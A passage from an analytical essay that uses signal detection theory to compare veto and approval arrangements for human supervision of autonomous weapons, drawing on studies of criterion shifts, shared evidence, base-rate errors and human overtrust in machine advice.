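The worked example also shows when a veto is the wrong arrangement. If a supervisor doesn't decide in time, the weapon should do what she would choose if she had no evidence of her own. After the machine's choice, the probability of hostility is 68 percent. When the cost ratio is above 0.47, that probability exceeds the threshold for firing, so the weapon should fire unless she vetoes it. Below 0.47, it should hold fire until she approves.

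Suppose firing on a civilian is five times as bad as wrongly sparing an attacker, and the supervisor runs out of time in one case in five. If she has a veto, the weapon fires on about 12 of the 45 civilians and wrongly spares 33 attackers. If the weapon needs her approval, it fires on about 3 civilians and wrongly spares 52 attackers. Under these assumptions, requiring approval does about a quarter less harm.

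### The cost ratio inside the machine

The machine in the example also has a criterion, set by its designers. Its error rates are equal, so its criterion is at the midpoint and its β is 1. When only one person in ten is hostile, that setting is best for someone who thinks missing an attacker is nine times as bad as killing a civilian. The designers may never have thought of it in those terms. A supervisor who gives the two errors equal weight will spend much of her time correcting for the criterion they set.

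Raising the machine's criterion could prevent more errors than adding the supervisor. With equal costs, the machine makes 50 errors per 1,000 people alone and 33 with the best possible supervisor. If its evidence follows the same bell-curve model, its d′ is 3.3, and raising its criterion to suit equal costs would cut the total to 26 without a supervisor. Adding her could reduce that further, but probably not by much, since an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar puts the pair's best combined sensitivity at 3.4. They find that a person and a machine help each other most when they are about equally good.

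But designers have to choose a setting before they know where the weapon will be used. A supervisor may know that a patrol came under fire a minute ago, which changes the cost ratio, or that a wedding party is on the road, which changes the odds. If nobody can update the machine with such facts, she can use them only through her veto.

Douer and Meyer built their model to measure how much a person contributes to such a system. They take the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire and calculate what share of it remains once the machine's classification of the object is known. This share is 0 if the supervisor always follows the machine and 1 if her choices are unrelated to its classification. In the worked example, it is about 0.24 when the two errors are equally bad, 0.09 when a wrongful veto is five times as bad as a wrongful engagement, and 0.43 when a wrongful engagement is five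 times as bad as a wrongful veto. So the worse it is to miss an attacker, the less even a perfect supervisor contributes.

### Fear and cost on the same scale

The best criterion, c, is ln β divided by d′, so multiplying the cost ratio by some factor moves c by the natural log of that factor divided by d′. At a d′ of 1.5, a fivefold change moves it by ln(5)/1.5, or 1.07 standard deviations. The 75-fold difference between troops who are nearby and a platoon caught in the open moves it by 2.9 standard deviations.

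The return fire in the police simulator lowered the criterion by about 0.26, if sensitivity stayed the same. Running the formula backwards turns this into a change in costs:

e^(0.26 × 1.5) = 1.48

At this d′, then, fear has about the same effect on the criterion as a 50 percent rise in the cost of a miss. A fivefold change in the cost ratio has about four times that effect. The comparison is only illustrative, because nobody knows the officers' d′ and a supervisor's may be quite different. At a d′ of 1, the same shift would match a 30 percent rise in the cost of a miss, and at a d′ of 3, a rise of nearly 120 percent.

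In the worked example with equal costs, shifting the criterion by 0.26 cuts the share of wrongful engagements that the supervisor stops from 60 to 50 percent, and the share of rightful ones she vetoes from 11 to 7 percent. Out of every 1,000 people tracked, the number of civilians the weapon fires on rises from about 18 to 23, and the number of attackers she spares falls from about 10 to 6. The civilian toll rises by a quarter, but her total errors rise only from 28 to 29, because a small shift near the best criterion mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other.

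Fear could do more damage by reducing sensitivity, as the threat of a shock did in the experiment by Koppold and colleagues. If the supervisor's d′ fell from 1.5 to 1, her total errors would rise from 28 to 37 even with the best possible criterion. Distance may therefore help mostly by letting her see and think clearly, and only a little by making her less ready to fire.

Misjudging how bad the two errors are relative to each other can do far more harm than the shift in criterion seen in the simulator. Suppose a wrongful veto is five times as bad as a wrongful engagement, but a calm and careful supervisor treats them as equal. If each wrongful engagement counts as one unit of harm, she causes 68 units, while the machine would have caused 45 with no supervisor to veto it.

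A criterion 0.26 too low in a supervisor's record would also be weak evidence of fear, because estimates of the harm a missed attacker would do can easily differ by more than a factor of 1.5.

### When the supervisor and the machine make the same mistakes

The worked example depends heavily on the assumption that the supervisor's evidence is independent of the machine's. Douer and Meyer suggest that this might hold if one set of evidence came from optical images and the other from electromagnetic signals. But many supervisors will watch video from the same camera as the machine. Meyer and Kuchar warn that a person and a machine will often have correlated information, which reduces the benefit of combining the two.

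The loss can be severe because the civilians the machine selects are the 5 percent it rates as most hostile. If a grainy picture leads the software to classify a shovel as a rifle, the supervisor may well mistake it for a rifle too.

Suppose the machine's evidence follows the bell-curve model and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the supervisor's. The civilians it chooses as targets will then look to her about one standard deviation more hostile than other civilians. Among the people she has to judge, the gap between the average civilian and the average attacker shrinks from 1.5 standard deviations to about 0.5. If she keeps the criterion that was best for independent evidence, she stops only 19 percent of wrongful engagements instead of 60 percent, and she still vetoes 9 percent of the rightful ones.

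Testing her on randomly chosen video clips would not reveal this problem. She would score a d′ of 1.5 on the test but do much worse on the job, where the machine gives her the civilians she is most likely to misjudge. A fair test would use only clips of people the machine had chosen.

Shared evidence can also make her too confident. Swets and colleagues point out that counting the same information twice doubles its impact. Suppose an image analyst reports that a man is hostile, but is only repeating the machine's label. A supervisor who takes this for a second, equally reliable source will multiply the odds by 19 again and put the probability that he is hostile at 98 percent, when it is still 68 percent. At a cost ratio of 0.04, which requires 96 percent, this mistake alone would lead her to let the machine fire.

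### When the supervisor has the wrong numbers

The formula depends on the share of attackers among the people the weapon tracks, which nobody knows precisely in war. Suppose a briefing leads the supervisor to believe it is 10 percent when it is really 1 percent. Out of 10,000 people tracked, the weapon selects 95 attackers and 495 civilians, so only 16 percent of its engagements are rightful.

Using the criterion for 10 percent enemies and equal costs, the supervisor lets the weapon fire on 198 civilians. With the best criterion for 1 percent, she would let it fire on 16, but she would also veto about 60 of the 95 attacks on real enemies. Even if her eyesight and values are good, the mistake puts her criterion 1.6 standard deviations too low, about six times the shift attributed to fear.

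The Patriot crews in Iraq faced an extreme form of this problem, with nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. A base rate can also change quickly. It may fall within an hour when fighters leave a village and families return, and a supervisor relying on the morning's intelligence will have no obvious sign that her criterion is out of date.

She also needs the machine's error rates, and rates measured on a test range may not hold in the field. If the false-alarm rate in the worked example were 15 percent instead of 5, the machine's choice would multiply the odds that a person is hostile by about 6 instead of 19. The probability that a chosen person is hostile would then be 41 percent, and with equal costs and no evidence of her own, she should veto.

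*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) shows that when the cost of an error is uncertain because it varies, the best criterion for the average cost differs from the average of the criteria that are best for each cost. Its example is a cyclist who decides by looking at the sky whether to ride to work, and may meet light or heavy rain.

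For a supervisor, the uncertainty may come from a radio call. Suppose she thinks troops are nearby but not engaged, with a cost ratio of 0.04. She then hears a garbled message. There is a 10 percent chance it means that attackers are about to overrun a platoon, in which case missing one would lead to ten deaths. The average cost ratio rises to slightly over 1, which lowers the probability she needs from 96 percent to 49 and puts the best criterion at −0.52. She might instead lower her criterion by only a tenth of the distance between the best settings for the two situations, which would leave it too high, at 1.28.

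That calculation is correct if the 10 percent figure is, but her decision then depends heavily on a number she has probably guessed. If the true chance had been 1 percent, the threshold would have been 88 percent. Spending half a minute asking the platoon to repeat its message could help her more than watching the man for another half minute.

### What waiting is worth

The discussion so far has given the supervisor only two options, but she might also hold the engagement and keep looking. Douer and Meyer leave time out of their model and list it as a topic for future work. Swets and colleagues note that when several actions are available, a decision-maker can set two or three thresholds instead of one. In a clinic, for example, the option between treating a patient and sending her home may be another scan.

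A second look raises sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar give the formula for two independent sources whose evidence a person combines perfectly:

combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Two looks with a d′ of 1.5 each therefore give a combined d′ of 2.12. In the worked example with equal costs, the supervisor would then stop 76 percent of wrongful engagements, up from 60 percent, and 8 percent of rightful ones, down from 11 percent.

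Waiting leaves a real attacker free to act. Suppose that attackers kill one soldier every ten minutes, that a veto delays the next chance to fire by ten minutes, and that a mistaken strike kills one civilian. The two errors then do equal harm. The table shows how long a delay the supervisor should accept for a second look that is as good as the first and independent of it.

| Probability of hostility after the first look | Chance of error if she decides now | Chance of error after a second look | Longest delay worth accepting |
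|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.8% | 30 seconds |
| 25% | 25% | 17.5% | 3 minutes |
| 50% | 50% | 22.7% | 5½ minutes |
| 75% | 25% | 17.5% | 1 minute |
| 95% | 5% | 4.8% | 2 seconds |

Waiting helps the supervisor most when she is undecided and hardly at all when she is already sure. A delay does harm only if the man is an attacker, so waiting is less risky when he is probably a civilian. She can therefore justify waiting three minutes if there is a 25 percent chance that he is an attacker, but only one minute if the chance is 75 percent, although her chance of error is the same.

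With these numbers, if a second look takes one minute, she should let the machine fire when the probability is above 75 percent, veto when it is below about 9 percent, and hold in between. Given the machine's choice, the probability is already 68 percent before she looks, so she should begin by holding.

A simple veto does not let the supervisor wait, unless the machine announces its choice well in advance or she has a button that pauses the engagement without cancelling it. In an approval arrangement, she can wait by doing nothing. The two arrangements are equivalent in Douer and Meyer's model, but they are no longer equivalent once time matters, although a pause button removes much of the difference.

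More time helps only if it brings new evidence. If the errors in the two looks correlate at 0.5, the combined d′ is 1.73 instead of 2.12. If she watches the same ambiguous shape on the same grainy video, d′ may hardly rise. Eight hours of watching did not correct the mistake about the car in Kabul. A view from another angle, or a call to someone who knows the street, would probably add more than another hour of the same video.

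When only a drone is at risk, no one dies because of a delay, and the supervisor can keep looking as long as there is anything new to learn. Heavy fire shortens the times in the table. If attackers were killing a soldier every minute and the next chance to fire came a minute after a veto, each delay would be a tenth as long, and a completely undecided supervisor would have 33 seconds.

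## Whether people apply the criterion the costs set

Most people in signal detection experiments do not follow these rules exactly. When costs or base rates change, they usually move their criterion in the right direction but seldom far enough. They also misjudge how much weight to give a machine's alert.

### Moving the criterion too little

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall in 319 people. Participants briefly saw two squares of dots and chose the one with more. In some trials, a correct answer on one side earned three points and a correct answer on the other earned one. In others, the researchers told participants that one side was three times as likely to be right. Both cues have a β of 3, so they should move the criterion equally far at the same d′. The table gives medians, measured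 from the midpoint.

| What participants knew | Actual criterion | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One side earned three times the points | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.67 to 0.74 |
| One side was three times as likely | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.76 to 0.95 |

People shifted their criterion about three quarters of the way to the best one when the odds changed, but only a third of the way when the rewards changed. The people without symptoms in Locke and Robinson's tone data also shifted theirs about a third of the way. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in older experiments with people.

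Suppose the supervisor in the worked example adjusts by these fractions. With troops nearby but not engaged, she lets the weapon fire on 6 of the 45 civilians it selects, while the best criterion would let it fire on fewer than one. If a wrongful veto is five times as bad as a wrongful engagement, she spares 7 of the 95 attackers, while the best criterion would spare 1.

A supervisor who adjusts her threshold for firing too little as the danger to troops changes will be too ready to fire when they are fairly safe and too reluctant when they are in mortal danger. Fear should do the most harm when danger is greatest, but this habit could lead even a calm supervisor to kill too many civilians when the danger is low.

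### Misjudging the machine

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students pick out faulty products by their length, first alone and then with an automated aid that advised them to reject or pass each one. The students had a d′ of 1.79 when working alone. Half then received an aid that was better at the task than they were, and the other half a worse one.

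| Aid | d′ of the aid alone | d′ of student and aid, no feedback | d′ of student and aid, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Weak | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Students with the strong aid would have done better by following its advice every time. The advice was right nine times out of ten, so each alert should have multiplied the odds of a fault by nine. Students without feedback multiplied the odds by only three or four, judging by how far their criterion moved.

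Students did worse with the weak aid than alone, and Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored it. But even a weak aid can help if its errors are unrelated to the user's, and an ideal user could have reached a d′ of about 2.0 with it, according to the formulas. The students moved their criterion by roughly the right amount, so giving the aid too much weight may not explain why they did worse. They may have looked less carefully once they had help, or been tired, since the aided trials always came last.

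In war, people can err by trusting automation too little or too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. It also cites a review which found that people over-rely on automation more when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Supervisors may therefore seldom notice the mistakes of a weapon that is nearly always right.

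*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that when the task was difficult, people sought an automated aid's help more often and the aid influenced them more. A supervisor is likely to depend on the machine most when the video is ambiguous, which may also be when the machine is least reliable.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how much people defer to a machine in a simulated drone campaign. In each of the first experiment's 12 trials, 135 undergraduates briefly saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether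 to fire a missile.

The researchers had programmed the robot to disagree with participants in half the trials, whether or not they were right, so its opinions were useless as evidence. Participants nevertheless reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications when it disagreed. They were right 72.1 percent of the time at first, but only 53.8 percent after a disagreement. They almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over all trials fell by only about half as much, to roughly 63 percent.

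The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, found an even higher reversal rate of 67.3 percent. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent when the machine disagreed. The researchers varied how human the machine seemed, but this made little difference. Participants reversed 65.1 percent of their answers even when a plain device gave its verdicts in a text box, so a label on a supervisor's screen might have a similar effect.

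The participants' behavior was more reasonable than it appears from these figures. In the second experiment, they rated the machine's ability at the task well above their own, and someone who believes that should often defer to it. They also had little chance to discover how good the machine was. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and a machine that was right 80 percent of the time would have agreed with a typical student in seven or eight of the 12 trials, compared with six for the machine they had. They were still wrong to assume, without evidence, that the machine was good.

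In both experiments, participants who had first seen an ally were less likely to reverse their judgment than those who had first seen an enemy. They leaned towards restraint in a task with no danger to themselves and no troops to protect. The researchers had told participants that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. This offers some support for the idea that people hold back when fear is absent. But the researchers had also shown participants pictures of children and of the devastation a drone strike causes, and nobody ran a comparison version with troops under fire.

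A supervisor with a veto can disagree with the machine only when it has chosen a target she thinks is a civilian. The lean towards restraint should make her keep to her veto more often than the overall figure implies. If she still abandoned 58 percent of her vetoes, she would stop 25 percent of wrongful engagements instead of 60 percent in the worked example with equal costs.

### Military users and advice about whose lives count

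Holbrook's participants were students and members of the public, and people with military training may do better. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Their training may be the reason, but cadets differ from other people in many ways, so the study could not prove it.

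*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a field study, raises a different worry. In it, 62 US military cadets spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then had to decide how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. About six million soldiers would die if the cadets spared every civilian, and about four million civilians would die if they spared every soldier.

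Before any advice, the typical cadet chose to sacrifice most of the soldiers and save most of the civilians, although this meant more deaths overall. That choice implies a *w* below 1, which gives a soldier's life less weight than a civilian's. The adviser then recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets (48 percent) changed their answers. When the same adviser recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and human advisers influenced the cadets about equally.

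Unlike Holbrook's robot, which changed what people believed about a target, these advisers changed how people weighed lives. A machine that recommends a strike "to protect the platoon" might therefore lower a supervisor's criterion without giving her any evidence about the man on her screen. Human advisers produced similar results, which suggests that a controller on the radio could do the same.

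The influence may not last, since about half of the cadets who had changed their answers went back to their original ones. Only one of the 62 ended up less protective of civilians than at the start, and about a third ended up more protective. However, every cadet received the advice to protect civilians second, so the study cannot show whether the first recommendation's influence would have faded without it. A supervisor may have to decide before anyone offers her the opposite view.

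### How people weigh the victims

People's decisions also depend on who the possible victim is and whether they know his identity. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked 2,204 people across five experiments whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse that held a dangerous enemy and one other person. Among Americans in the first study, 24.2 percent approved when the other person was an innocent civilian, 77.9 percent when he was another enemy fighter and 58.5 percent when nobody knew who he was.

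People mostly seem to have assumed that the unidentified man was an enemy. In a follow-up, participants put the chance of this at 58 percent on average, although the story gave no evidence either way. If 58 percent of people had treated him as a known fighter and the rest as a known civilian, about 55 percent would have approved, close to the actual figure. So the value they placed on his life may have roughly matched the odds they assumed, and their mistake may have been to assume such high odds. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders should start by presuming that such a person is a civilian.

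The result is less general than it appears. When Danielson and colleagues repeated the study in the United Kingdom, only 32.5 percent of participants approved of bombing the unidentified man, not significantly more than approved of bombing an innocent civilian. In every version, the pilot was aiming at a real enemy, so participants were judging harm to a bystander. A supervisor who mistakes a farmer for a fighter makes a different error from one who accepts harm to a bystander, though assuming that strangers are hostile would encourage both.

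*Trolley dilemma in the sky* compared 172 civilian students with 75 Air Force cadets and found no difference between their choices. Both groups were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five when that person was their commander or a relative, especially in the military version of the dilemma. Only 22 cadets took the military version, so the study could have missed a small or moderate difference between the groups.

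*Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* reports another recent experiment, which did find a difference. Participants played a commander deciding whether to admit civilians fleeing shelling to a military camp. About 80 percent of military participants refused, while civilians split about evenly. Those military participants often justified their choice by its long-term effects on the deployment. They might also see holding fire as a risk to the mission, but neither experiment asked anyone to judge whether a person was hostile.

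### When doing nothing means firing

The same person might behave differently when she can veto shots than when she must approve each one, because acting mistakenly would block a justified shot in the first case and allow an unjustified one in the second.

| Arrangement | Wrongful engagement | Sparing a real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves each shot | She acts | She does nothing |
| Supervisor has a veto | She does nothing | She acts |

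Kahn and colleagues cite research consistently finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A supervisor who expects to be judged this way has a reason to withhold approval if the weapon needs it to fire, and a reason not to intervene if the weapon will fire unless she vetoes it.

The effect could be large. Suppose the two errors are equally bad, but the supervisor gives twice as much weight to an error she makes by acting as to one she makes by not acting. In the worked example, she would let the weapon fire on about 11 of the 45 civilians if it needed her approval, and on about 26 if it fired unless she vetoed it. The number of real attackers she spared would fall from about 21 to 4. Her criterion would shift by 0.92, more than three times the shift attributed to the cannon, even though her eyesight, her values and the danger stayed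 the same.

A machine's involvement may weaken blame further. Tossell and colleagues review evidence that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. When a weapon kills a civilian because its supervisor did not veto the shot, the machine erred by acting and the supervisor by failing to act, and people tend to blame each of them less for that kind of error.

Official blame may deter more strongly than observers' opinions. A supervisor who knows of the reprimands after Uruzgan may fear the same. But such cases concern people who fired, ordered an attack or passed on misleading reports. They are weak evidence of how a commander would treat someone who watched a machine make the mistake, or someone whose veto led to a soldier's death.

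People can overcome a harmful default when the facts are clear. When the one person they would kill was an ordinary soldier, most participants in *Trolley dilemma in the sky* appear to have redirected the missile within the ten seconds allowed. But a supervisor has to act on only a suspicion that the machine is wrong.

Requiring approval would not solve every problem, because a supervisor who trusts the machine too much will approve its mistakes. Holbrook's participants had to choose to launch each missile, and they still followed random advice.

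### Setting the criterion in advance

If supervisors are unlikely to find the best criterion under pressure, commanders could try to set it for them beforehand.

Before a mission, a commander could state how bad each error is relative to the other, for example that killing a civilian is five times as bad as wrongly sparing an attacker. The supervisor would then not have to weigh those lives while a controller pleads for help, and investigators could compare her vetoes with the stated ratio.

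People adjust their criterion too little even when they know the payoffs exactly, as Zheng's participants did. Raising the stakes may not help. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a task in which participants had almost no useful evidence and could have avoided "critical" errors by following a simple rule. Their average rate of critical errors was still at least 25 percent, even with admonishing feedback after each one. Results were similar with a personal financial penalty.

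A commander could exaggerate the ratio to compensate. But if people move only a third of the way on a logarithmic scale, he would have to state a ratio of 27 to get the behaviour that suits a ratio of 3, and supervisors would stop believing him once they noticed. Telling them how often the machine's past targets turned out to be civilians might work better, since people respond more fully to odds than to payoffs. But someone would have to investigate the strikes to find that figure, and it may not hold in other places.

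Another remedy is to require a second look. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. In an experiment they cite, such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals.

The study's results give a reason for doubt. Participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and could take as long as they liked over it, but most still gave way to the robot. Watching the same video again with the machine's label still in mind may also not be worth the delay.

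Asking someone who has seen neither the label nor the radio traffic would probably be more useful. The analysts who reported children at Uruzgan were closer to that position than the Predator crew was, but the crew discounted their reports. An independent opinion therefore needs some authority, such as a rule against firing until both people agree. That rule would spare more civilians and more attackers, so it suits situations where the cost ratio is low.

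The last remedy is to make the weapon hold fire by default unless troops are under attack. Because people are reluctant to act, this default protects civilians when a delay does little harm. It would have favoured restraint at Uruzgan, where nobody in the vehicles was shooting.

But "under attack" is a poor substitute for the cost ratio. In the worked example, the troops under fire would qualify for the exception, although their cost ratio of 0.3 is too low to justify a weapon that fires by default. The rule can also exclude cases that warrant the exception. If the car in Kabul had been carrying a bomb, nobody would have been under fire until it exploded.

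The exception would also have covered many of the unplanned airstrikes that Human Rights Watch recorded as killing civilians in Afghanistan. Commanders could limit the exception to units in danger of being overrun, but they would often have to rely on a frightened soldier's radio call to know when it applied.

Changing the default mid-mission creates a further risk. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends consistent design to reduce confusion and over-reliance on machines. A supervisor who has spent hours with a weapon that fires only with her approval may keep waiting after the default changes, even though the weapon will now fire unless she objects.
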